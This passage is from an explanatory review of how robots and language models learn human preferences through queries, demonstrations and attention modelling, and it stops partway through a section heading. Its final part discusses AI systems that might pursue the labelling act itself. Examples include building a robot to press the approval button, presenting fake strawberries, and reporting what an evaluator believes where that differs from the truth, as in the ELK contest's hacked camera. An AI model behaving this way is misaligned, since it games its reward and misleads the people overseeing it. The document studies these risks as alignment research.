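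In *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, Franzese, Celemin and Kober made label queries more informative by letting the person correct the robot by hand. Someone shows the robot how to reach for a cup on a coaster. When the cup and coaster are later separated, the robot keeps both as possible targets, moves towards one, and waits. If the person pushes it in another direction, the robot rules out that target and any others on the wrong side.

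Twelve students used this system to teach a robot to stack boxes. A push took about a second, while a demonstration took about two minutes. Teaching took at most half as long as with a system that picked a target at random and needed a new demonstration after each mistake, and the students reported a lower workload. But the robot treats a lack of response within a time limit as approval, so a teacher who looks away can confirm the wrong target.

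### Asking for a reason along with the choice

A comparison can also include a feature query. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two driving styles they preferred and which feature was most responsible for that preference. In their model, the probability that someone names a feature grows with the exponential of its weight times the size of the difference in that feature between the two styles.

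This makes even the original chatbot pairs informative. With the exponential's scale set to 1, a person with weights (2, 0) gives correctness as the reason 88% of the time, a person with (1, 1) 50% of the time, and a person with (0, 2) 12% of the time. The reason therefore provides 0.32 bits of information, the same as a choice between a correct short answer and a wrong long one.

Ten people each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a feature query. In new driving situations, they preferred the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated the feature queries as useful despite the extra work. In a pilot study, people's comparisons were more consistent when they also answered a feature query, possibly because the program then chose pairs that differed in fewer features.

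Basu and colleagues found that letting people answer "I don't know" improved learning in simulations. But most of the benefit of asking about features disappeared when the researchers also chose questions using a model of when people would give that answer. They had expected a better model of the person to help, and suggest that it worked badly with volume removal, their method for selecting questions.

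Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from the features that people leave out. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, their method treats weight as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same label. If someone comparing the chatbot answers said "because it is correct", the method would add a pair in which a correct short answer is preferred to a wrong long one, a comparison the original data lacked.

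In a study with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, this method learned more accurate rewards than plain comparisons did, particularly when few features mattered. People who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons, whereas people who had to give a preference on every feature did. With such small groups, a modest increase in time could have gone unnoticed. Peng and colleagues also gave participants the reward function to apply, so they knew the true reasons for their choices. Outside an experiment, people may leave out a feature because they forgot it.

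### Questions from language models

The robots above need a list of features to ask about, but a language model can ask about anything it can describe. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE, a framework in which a model interviews a person and then predicts that person's judgements. GPT-4 generated examples for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open questions. For instance, someone who likes articles about tennis may follow professional matches or want to improve their own serve, and the model can ask which.

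The researchers recruited 388 people and gave each up to five minutes to convey their preferences about online articles, the ethics of stealing bread, or the rules for a valid email address. GATE predicted people's judgements better than prompts they wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also counted how quickly it learned. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread was not conclusive. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so.

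The email task shows why a written description can mislead. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. A concrete example can reveal an exception the person didn't think of when stating the rule.

GATE leaves the choice of question to the model's judgement. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model write out possible solutions and then choose the question with the highest information gain across them. This resolved ambiguity better than having the model reason only about which question to ask. *BED-LLM* (2025) also chose questions by information gain, to learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users. Its recommendations got higher ratings than those from ordinary prompting, and the advantage was clearest when different kinds of model asked and answered the questions.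 *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained the questioner, which learned to begin with broad questions and move on to details.

A model that can ask a good question may still not ask it. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that a fairly sophisticated system could work out what the user would say about a new image, so the difficulty would be getting it to act on that knowledge. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that current language models have a similar problem: they can often recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked directly, but they rarely ask for clarification by default. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them even less likely to ask. The paper recommends training that rewards clarifying questions and expressions of uncertainty as well as accurate answers.

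### When an answer would change nothing

Information gain measures how much a question reveals about the reward, but that information may not change what the system should do. Suppose the three sets of weights are still equally likely, and the chatbot must choose between a correct long answer and a wrong short one. The correct long answer scores higher under all three, so asking about correctness and length would waste the person's time. If the chatbot must choose between a correct short answer and a wrong long one, both have an expected reward of 1. Asking the person to compare such answers raises the expected reward of the better choice to 1.51, so the question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 0.51.

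*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation in a system called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after each, and subtracts a penalty for asking. If asking is then no better than acting at once, the system acts.

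In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake, REVOIR often acted first and relied on the correction. The users were simulated by language models, so the test did not measure how real people would react to the questions or the mistakes.

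Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

### When the intended concept is not among the rivals

All these calculations assume that one of the rival interpretations is right. If none is, the learner can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose the person cares only about politeness, and the correct long answers in the original pairs also happened to be polite. The learner considers only correctness and length, with the same three sets of weights as before. It asks the person to choose between correct short answers and wrong long ones, in pairs where politeness is unrelated to either feature. The person picks each kind about half the time.

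After ten such choices, five each way, the learner gives the weights (1, 1) a probability of 97%. These weights predict even odds, so they fit the answers well, but for the wrong reason. Another such question would now yield an expected 0.01 bits of information, so a learner that stops when questions become uninformative would probably stop here. More questions about correctness and length would not reveal the importance of politeness.

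Adding rival interpretations lets a robot consider more possible goals, but it may then need more corrections to find the right one. Franzese and colleagues describe a person who places a cup midway between a spoon and a cereal box. A robot that considers only one object at a time will put the cup in the wrong place on a larger table, whichever object it chooses. The researchers therefore add an interpretation for every pair of objects, which raises the number of interpretations from 6 to 21 when there are six objects. The robot would still miss a goal that depended on three objects.

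The learner can also look for signs that none of the rivals is right, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does by checking how well its features explain a correction. In the politeness example, however, a person who values correctness and length equally would also produce even odds. To notice the problem, the learner would have to repeat a question or find that another feature predicts the person's choices.

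Open questions can bring in a concept that the learner had not considered, because the person can say "I want it to be polite". *BED-LLM* acknowledges that it may be hard to define a complete set of possible preferences in advance, and REVOIR can propose new interpretations after each message from the user. A person who can only choose between two answers, or only say yes or no, cannot introduce a new concept. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, one teacher answered "yes" to the robot, then wrote in the questionnaire that the method would work only with a full box of cereal.

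## Features the teacher did not attend to

A learner with the right features can still misread the demonstrations, because the teacher may not have attended to all of those features. If a teacher cares about the laptop but concentrates on the cup, the learner may give the laptop a weight near zero. To correct that mistake, the learner has to find out why the distance to the laptop varied between demonstrations.

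### Indifference, inattention and irrelevance

A feature can vary freely across demonstrations because the teacher is indifferent to it, as the owner of a broken laptop might be to coffee near the keyboard. It can also vary because the teacher is inattentive, caring about the laptop but busy with something else. Or the feature may be irrelevant to the task, as distance from the apple is for almost anyone carrying coffee. The true weight is zero in cases of indifference and irrelevance. General knowledge is often enough to recognise that a feature is irrelevant, but only the teacher can confirm indifference.

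In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, Merker and colleagues model attention by changing the Boltzmann formula. The usual version has a single β for the whole reward, and theirs has one for each feature:

P(x | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(x) + β₂w₂φ₂(x) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(x))

A high βᵢ means that the teacher consistently attends to feature i, and βᵢ = 0 means that the teacher ignores it.

This formula uses attention and weight only through their product βᵢwᵢ, so the product can be inferred from demonstrations but its two factors can't. If all features shared a single β, doubling it and halving every weight would also leave the predictions unchanged, but the ratios between the weights, which determine the best path, could still be inferred. When each feature has its own β, even those ratios can't be inferred.

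Suppose a teacher chooses between two paths that are identical except that one is one unit farther from the laptop. The teacher chooses the farther path with probability σ(βw).

| Teacher | Weight on distance | Attention | Chance of the wider path | Chance after a request to watch the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Distracted | 2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Nearly indifferent | 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

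Ordinary demonstrations cannot distinguish the distracted teacher from the nearly indifferent one, however many there are. The two teachers behave differently in the last column, which assumes that a request raises attention to 1. The request is an experiment on the teacher, much as moving the apple is an experiment on the scene.

### The same confusion in surveys

Economists have the same difficulty when they ask people to choose between options that differ in several attributes. When a respondent ignores some of the attributes, they call it attribute non-attendance. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) argue in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* that many studies had mistaken weak preferences for inattention, and that the high rates of non-attendance those studies implied should be reappraised.

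Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, show how much a model can overestimate inattention. They asked 404 health workers to choose between hypothetical jobs that differed in six attributes, such as salary and workload. A simple model, in which everyone who attends to an attribute gives it the same weight, implied that all of the community health workers ignored salary and 70% ignored facility quality. A model that let the weights vary from person to person fitted the choices better and put inattention at 0% for every attribute except workload, where it was 68%.

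The flexible model can tell a weak preference from no influence, but it cannot explain why an attribute had no influence. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* that a respondent may ignore an attribute because it is unimportant to them or because ignoring it makes a hard choice easier. The model also relies on comparing many respondents, whereas a household robot may have only one teacher.

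Simpler questions can reduce inattention. Jiang and colleagues analysed choices by 1,432 Australians between pairs of health states, each described by five attributes. When the two states differed on all five, an estimated 22% to 28% of respondents attended to all five, depending on how the researchers constructed the pairs. When the states agreed on two attributes, 28% to 54% did. These estimates come from a model that gives all attentive people the same weights, so some of the apparent inattention may be weak preference. But the researchers assigned respondents to the sets of pairs at random, so weak preferences should have been about equally common in each group.

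A low reward weight cannot always explain a teacher's inattention to a feature. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. The researchers generated 100 of its trajectories and searched for the reward, amount of randomness and discount rate that best explained them. In the scenario they had chosen, no combination adequately captured the driving. Behaviour alone can therefore sometimes reveal limited attention, but only to a learner with a more detailed model of how people plan.

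### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), uses the spread of the demonstrations to look for features the teacher neglected. For example, distances from the laptop vary more when the teacher isn't thinking about it than when the teacher keeps well away from it every time.

The size of the effect follows from the formula. Suppose a path can pass the laptop at any distance between 0 and 1, and every distance is equally easy. The variance of the distances is 0.083 when βw is zero, but falls to 0.010 when βw is 10 because most paths then pass at a distance near 1.

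A raw variance is hard to interpret because some features vary more than others whatever the teacher does. ASQ therefore builds two reference distributions for each feature, which give the probability of an observed variance when the teacher attends to the feature and when the teacher does not. The researchers simulate teachers who attend to every possible subset of the features, with 20 demonstrations from each. They repeatedly draw ten of these demonstrations, compute each feature's variance, and record whether the simulated teacher was attending to that feature.

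The program then compares hypotheses about which set of features the teacher neglected. It treats the variances as independent, so the likelihood of a hypothesis is the product of one factor per feature. Suppose the observed spread in laptop distance is six times as likely if the teacher ignored that feature as if they attended to it, while the spread in the cup's tilt is nine times as likely if they attended to it as if they ignored it. If all the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the most probable one is now that the teacher neglected laptop distance but not tilt.

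Distances from the apple would also be scattered, and a robot that asked about every scattered feature would waste the teacher's time. ASQ therefore first uses a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) to remove irrelevant features. The prompt describes the task and asks whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary, with instructions to exclude a feature if its importance is unclear.

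Variance can show neglect only if the feature had room to vary. If the laptop stands in a far corner, careful and careless teachers will both pass it at about the same distance, so reference demonstrations from the same table would show little difference between attention and neglect. Reference demonstrations from more varied tables could be worse, since the program might infer care from the small spread. Merker and colleagues also acknowledge that features are often correlated, which breaks the independence assumption, and that a teacher's attention may vary within a single demonstration.

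Tracking a teacher's eyes may not reliably show which features the teacher cares about. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that where people look changes systematically with the device they use to control the robot. Devices that restrict view or movement more strongly lead people to use their gaze more to monitor the controls. A teacher who watches the gripper may be struggling with the device, and may still care about the laptop.

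### Requesting new demonstrations

Once ASQ has identified a neglected feature, the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle it and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. Because the teacher attended to different features in the original and new demonstrations, ASQ models the two sets differently. It assigns a low β to the neglected features and a high β to the others for the original set, and does the reverse for the new set. It then searches for the one set of weights that best explains both sets of demonstrations.

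As a simplified example, suppose uprightness and laptop distance both have a true weight of 1. The teacher attends only to uprightness in ten original demonstrations and only to laptop distance in three new ones. If a learner pools all 13 with the same β, it treats the original demonstrations as evidence that laptop distance doesn't matter and the new ones as evidence that uprightness doesn't. For small weights and features that vary independently by similar amounts, the estimates are about 10/13 = 0.77 for uprightness and 3/13 = 0.23 for laptop distance. With the correct β for each set, each set determines only the weight of the feature the teacher attended to, and both estimates are 1.

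Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ with a simulated arm and teacher. The teacher ignored one or two of the four relevant features in ten initial demonstrations, then gave up to five more on request. The researchers scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest, as a fraction of the range across all test paths. When the teacher had ignored one feature, ASQ did better than requests about randomly chosen features in all four cases, and nearly matched a version that was given the right answer. When the teacher had ignored two, ASQ's advantage varied with the pair. The advantage remained after the researchers added distractors such as the apple.

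Ignoring a feature did not always make the learned reward worse. When the teacher ignored the cup's height above the table, the reward scored well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features also happened to be good on height.

These tests favor the method because the simulated teachers follow the same formula as the learner and either attend to a feature reliably or ignore it completely. Real teachers probably neglect features to varying degrees, which would be harder to detect from the variance.

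### What twelve people taught the arm

In a user study, 12 people physically guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. The researchers started from a fixed set of demonstrations that underspecified distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Each participant gave three new demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first showed how it would currently move the mug. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

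| Condition | Reweighted by attention? | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | No | −0.018 |
| Rollout | No | −0.016 |
| Explanation | No | −0.017 |
| Explanation | Yes | +0.021 |

The extra unguided demonstrations made the reward worse. So did those that followed an explanation, until the researchers reweighted them. The simplified case above doesn't predict this, since even pooled demonstrations should have taught the learner something about the laptop. The participants' demonstrations may have been noisier than the original set and weakened what the learner had learned well from it, but the researchers did not test this.

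Most of the benefit seems to have come from the reweighting. When the researchers applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant, although explanations still did slightly better. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies reweighting, because without it the robot has no information about what a person was attending to. That is a sound reason to name the feature, but the study provides little evidence that naming it led people to give more informative demonstrations. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

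After an explanation, participants mostly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the problem. The explanations also made their demonstrations more variable on the features the robot had not mentioned, possibly because they took less care over them. On average, however, they kept almost the same distance from the laptop as in the unguided condition (0.380 compared with 0.378).

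Participants disagreed about what the robot was asking for, which that average does not show. Some thought "focusing on distance to the laptop" meant showing a safe working distance, and moved closer to it than before. Others kept as far away as they could. In the task about the person, the standard deviation of the distance rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with an explanation. The robot had identified the feature, but its request did not specify what people should show about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

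Participants did not find the explanation condition significantly less demanding. Five preferred it, five preferred the rollout, and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred the rollout liked having a specific path to correct.

### A prior with three parts

Asking for more demonstrations makes the teacher repeat a task they have already found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. The robot chooses its queries by information gain, like the methods in the previous section.

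To choose informative queries, a robot must know which feature weights are uncertain, and demonstrations can mislead it about this. If the teacher ignored the laptop in ten demonstrated paths, a standard learner treats them as strong evidence that the laptop's weight in the reward is near zero. The learner is then confidently wrong and must use its first queries to correct the mistake.

The new method edits the learner's beliefs before the first query. It summarises what the demonstrations imply about the weights as a normal distribution, then uses ASQ's diagnosis to divide the features into three groups. For features the teacher taught well, it keeps the estimate. For neglected features, it replaces the estimate with a flat distribution, which favours no value over another. For irrelevant features, it centres the distribution on zero.

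The table gives an invented example. Each entry is an estimated weight and its standard deviation.

| Feature | Diagnosis | From the demonstrations | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | Taught well | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| Distance from the laptop | Neglected | 0.05 ± 0.10 | Flat |
| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The apple's standard deviation depends on how confident a language model is that the apple is irrelevant. The program asks the model ten times. If nine of the ten answers are "irrelevant", the program multiplies the typical precision of the well-taught features (one divided by the variance, here 100) by 0.9. This gives a precision of 90, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11.

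Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop, so the pairs of paths with the highest information gain tend to differ in their distance from it. The robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it when comparing the paths. The learner then treats the answer as reflecting only that feature and sets β to zero for all the others.

Merker and colleagues tested the edited prior in two simulated scenes, one with the coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the reward averaged 13.0% higher than with standard preference learning after five queries, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

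Most of the improvement appears to come from discarding misleading evidence. A version that only moved the irrelevant features towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full method. A version that summarised the demonstrations as a normal distribution without editing it did worse than the standard method.

The quality of the prior depends on how accurately the program identifies the features the teacher neglected. If it wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a correct estimate, and the robot has a worse reward until new answers restore that estimate.

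### When attention stays on one feature too long

In the simulations, explanations eventually did harm when the teacher had neglected only one feature. The learned reward improved over the first few queries and then got worse.

This happens because answers about the laptop alone cannot show how much the laptop matters compared with everything else. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so as answers accumulate in favour of avoiding the laptop, its weight grows and the others have to shrink. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the weight on uprightness can be no more than √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44. Even if the person cares equally about both, the robot would then give the laptop at least twice as much weight as uprightness.

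Merker and colleagues suggest broadening what the person attends to once the neglected feature is better understood, but they don't settle when to do this or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people. One of their participants had noticed the underlying problem and was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest.

In the user study, 12 new participants compared simulated paths in the coffee scene. Each worked with both the standard and the edited prior, with and without explanations, and answered ten queries for each of two neglected features. The edited prior and the explanations each improved the final reward significantly. Used alone, they helped by similar amounts, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

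Explanations helped the learner with the standard prior, which is surprising because they had made that learner worse in the simulations. The simulated people weighed every feature correctly without guidance, so directing their attention only removed information. Real people watching two animated paths probably cannot weigh four features at once, and may answer more reliably about one. The combination of prior and explanation was still the best after ten queries, so the study does not show when a decline would begin with real people.

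Explanations also lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale and made the queries easier to answer. But participants did not rank the versions with explanations significantly higher, and one liked balancing the features personally. People answering queries reported much less physical demand than those who had guided the arm in the earlier study (3.8 compared with 31.7), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

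A real robot arm carried a knife near a box that stood in for a cat. After ten queries, the standard method's best paths still passed closer to the cat if the original demonstrations had neglected it, while the edited prior's paths stayed clear of it.

### A teacher who really is indifferent

The two user studies test how to direct people's attention to a feature that matters, but they leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding out whether it matters. The researchers told every participant all four objectives and repeated them before each condition, so no one had reason to be indifferent to the laptop.

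If the teacher is indifferent to a feature, the robot's request for demonstrations could create a false preference. Someone who doesn't mind coffee near the laptop may hear that the robot is uncertain about the distance, assume it matters, and steer around the laptop to be helpful. ASQ would treat those demonstrations as the most reliable evidence about the laptop. For future work, Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters and only then request demonstrations.

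The studies did not test the diagnosis on real people either. In both, the researchers supplied the correct neglected feature, and in the second, a simulated teacher produced the original demonstrations. This isolates the effect of the explanations but does not show whether a busy person's neglect produces the spread that ASQ is designed to detect. Each study had only 12 participants and used a short list of predefined features.

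Another risk is that the filter for irrelevant features will tend to remove a concern that only this teacher has, such as keeping coffee away from a treasured pen, because it is based on what a typical person would consider necessary. In the second method, answers to ordinary queries could gradually overcome the initial assumption that the pen is irrelevant, but answers that follow an explanation could not, because the learner assumes that the teacher was ignoring everything except the named feature.

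### Asking whether the feature matters

An earlier method asks the person directly. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a visible failure instead of a pattern in the demonstrations. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner may not realise that the glass is the problem, since the table or the mug's position could equally have confused the robot.

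The owner demonstrates the correct movement. The program then edits the robot's image of the scene, changing one property after another, to find the fewest changes that would make the robot's actions match the demonstration. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, the program shows the owner the failed attempt beside the successful one and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the program copies the demonstration with the mug in every material it knows and trains the robot on these copies, which work much like ties.

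The method corrects the opposite mistake from ASQ. The robot with the glass mug depends on an irrelevant property, whereas the robot near the laptop ignores one that matters. The method also relies on the owner reporting a failure after it happens, while ASQ can raise a question before anyone puts the robot to work.

In a pilot study with five participants, none could identify the relevant properties better than chance without the comparison. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For example, when asked about a robot that should put an object on a blue pan, they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because they didn't imagine that the target could be anything but a pan.

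In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses about simulated robots. They identified the cause of a failure significantly more often after seeing the successful alternative, and the advantage was greatest in the setting with the most shapes and colours. More accurate answers also made later training more efficient.

When the changed property mattered to the assigned goal, as colour does in "go to the blue object", participants correctly refused to call it irrelevant 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore a property that mattered. The training experiments used only properties that were irrelevant, so they do not measure the harm from such mistakes.

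Peng and colleagues' method also requires a list of properties, a program that can edit them realistically, and a search through every possible edit. It treats each property as either fixed at one value or free to take any value, so a user cannot specify that blue or green objects are acceptable but red ones are not.

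## The thing labelled and the act of labelling it

Every aspect considered so far, such as a path's distance from the laptop or an answer's length, is a property of the outcome itself. But a label also depends on someone looking at the outcome, forming an opinion and recording it. These steps also accompany approval in the training data, so a learner could mistake any of them for the intended aspect.

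*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a 2016 Arbital entry by the alignment researcher Yudkowsky, describes people who want a very capable AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it this goal, one person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. The button press is the label, and it is the last step in a causal chain in which a farm grows a strawberry, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and the second sees it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses the button.

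The teachers mean the strawberry, but the labels also fit "something that looks like a strawberry", "something the labeller believes is a strawberry" and "anything that leads to the button being pressed". A system that learned one of these other goals might make a convincing plastic strawberry or build a small robot to press the button.

### Which link best predicts the label

Yudkowsky's argument has three steps:

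1. The labels record the last link in the chain, which is the button press.
2. Later links predict the labels at least as well as earlier ones, and better when the labeller makes mistakes.
3. A capable enough learner, selected for how well it predicts the labels, will therefore come to track the labelling instead of the strawberry.

The table tests this on 100 invented cases. The last row counts how many labels each concept predicts correctly.

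| Object on the pedestal | Cases | Is a strawberry | Looks like one | Labeller believes it is one | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strawberry | 58 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apple | 36 | No | No | No | No |
| Plastic strawberry | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plastic strawberry with a visible price tag | 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| White strawberry | 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
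| Scarf, as the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Correct predictions | 100 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

The first step is hard to dispute, but the chain can continue past the button press. A computer then stores the label, calculates a reward and adjusts the learner. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several similar things a trained system might pursue.

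The second step holds if earlier links affect the label only through the later one. The later link then carries at least as much information about the label as the earlier ones, by the data processing inequality. "Looks like a strawberry" doesn't meet this condition, because a price tag can change the labeller's mind without changing the object's shape or colour. If all four plastic strawberries had visible tags, "is a strawberry" would predict 98 labels and "looks like a strawberry" only 95. So when the labeller is careful, the truth can predict labels better than appearances do. But no concept can do better than the button press, which always predicts all 100.

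The third step also requires the learner to have information about the labeller, because a program that sees only the pedestal cannot predict a mistake in the control room. Yudkowsky therefore assumes a learner that understands the whole chain.

Better prediction must also justify the extra complexity. In Marty and colleagues' compression account, described earlier, the length of an account is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. If "it is a strawberry" is wrong for 5% of labels and "the labeller believes it is a strawberry" is wrong for 1%, the corrections take about 0.29 and 0.08 bits per label respectively. If the belief rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, it gives the shorter account only after about 4,900 labels. It would never do so if the labeller never erred. A learner that already has a detailed model of people would need far fewer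 extra bits to state the belief rule.

### Mistakes with a pattern

A labeller's mistakes can influence new predictions only if they follow a pattern. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of the argument. In its setup, the evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The paper shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent will say what the evaluator believes, even where the agent's own best guess differs. But it defines a robustly capable agent as one that earns the most reward possible under any change in conditions. Since the reward is for matching the evaluator, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such an agent.

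Their other main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels code as working or broken. A learner that detects broken code and a learner that predicts the engineer's verdict behave identically until they meet a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. If the training method does not distinguish between equally capable learners, it may produce either one. This is ordinary underspecification, and a suitable inductive bias could still favour the learner that detects broken code.

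Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested what learners pick up from a fallible grader. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After models were trained with this grader, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance. The models had memorised individual mistakes that the grader accepted.

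Mistakes about a whole category did carry over to new questions. Several language models used as graders rejected some correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included 12 of this kind that the untrained model answered correctly. Yue and Vance copied one grader's verdicts and changed only those on these 12 answers. They then tested the trained Llama model on new questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before training. It refused to answer 5% of them when all 12 training answers had been accepted, and 90% when all 12 had been rejected.

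But the model had not become an accurate copy of its grader. With the strictest graders, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own grader would have accepted. It had learned a cruder rule about a kind of question, which matched neither the truth nor the grader's opinion. The experiment supports the claim that regular mistakes change what a learner tracks, but not that the learner ends up tracking the labeller. A more capable learner with more labels might come closer to doing so.

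### Why more examples do not settle it

A contrast pair can separate correctness from length because the two concepts predict different labels for a correct short answer and a wrong long one. The same approach fails when one of the concepts is the labelling itself, because every real test returns a label and "whatever gets the button pressed" predicts that label by definition. If the system puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, the labeller presses the button, which counts against "is a strawberry". If the system presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, that also counts against "the labeller believes it is a strawberry".

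*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from rewards. The agent may decide that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

Every mislabelled object makes the intended aspect fit the data worse, whereas in the earlier examples of underspecification it fitted as well as its rivals. Collecting more labels from the same fallible person therefore strengthens the evidence for the wrong concept.

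Better labelling can still rule out the earlier links. If the labeller cuts every object open, they won't press the button for plastic strawberries, which excludes "looks like a strawberry". The remaining candidate is "whatever this more careful labeller believes".

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, considered taking this further in a 2022 contest on how to make an AI system report what it knows. One proposal was to train on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the learner would extrapolate to the truth. The center's *ELK prize results* objects that the learner might instead extrapolate to an evaluator who is more careful than any in training but can still be fooled. This would hardly matter for strawberries, but it matters more for outcomes that even a very careful person cannot check.

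### Ways to point past the label

The contest concerned a system that predicts what a camera will show and a "reporter" that answers questions about the scene, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. An honest reporter uses the predictor's information about the diamond. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person watching the camera would give. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to hide the theft, only the honest reporter says the diamond is gone.

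The contest drew 197 proposals, and the organisers gave counterexamples to the main types. The counterexamples describe ways a proposal could fail, sometimes under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

#### Penalising late or complex causes

A developer could forbid the learned concept from depending on the learner's model of the labeller. Yudkowsky worries that the concept could still reflect the labeller's psychology indirectly, by including very complicated properties of the object that happen to determine whether a person would mistake it for a strawberry. That concept would predict the labels better than "strawberry" does, so training would favour it. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and suggests, for example, capping the concept's complexity once the learner knows strawberries well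 enough.

Another version penalises the reporter for using many parts of the predictor, on the theory that a human simulator must use the predicted camera images while an honest reporter can directly use the predictor's representation of the diamond. But the Alignment Research Center points out that determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than determining what is true, in which case the penalty favours the human simulator.

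#### Asking about described cases

Instead of making a plastic strawberry to test a person's concept, the system could describe one and ask whether it would count. A person who would mistake the object for a real strawberry can still reject the description, because it says that the strawberry is plastic.

The reply is also a label, so a learner could come to favour whatever descriptions win approval. The method also depends on the description mentioning the relevant fact. If a system describes "a ripe, red strawberry shape", a yes doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The method works best with a system that has not yet learned to influence the answers.

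#### Staying close to labelled instances

Yudkowsky also considers a system that achieves its goal in ways as similar as possible to the approved examples. If every strawberry in training came from a supermarket, the system buys the same brand from the same shop. It does not build a button-pressing robot, because nothing like that happened in training.

Such a system cannot use any solution that nobody has shown it. It also needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one raises the original question of which feature matters, because a plastic strawberry is close to a real one in appearance but not in origin. Three of the approved examples in the table were plastic, so even a perfectly cautious system could copy them.

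#### Fixing the concept early

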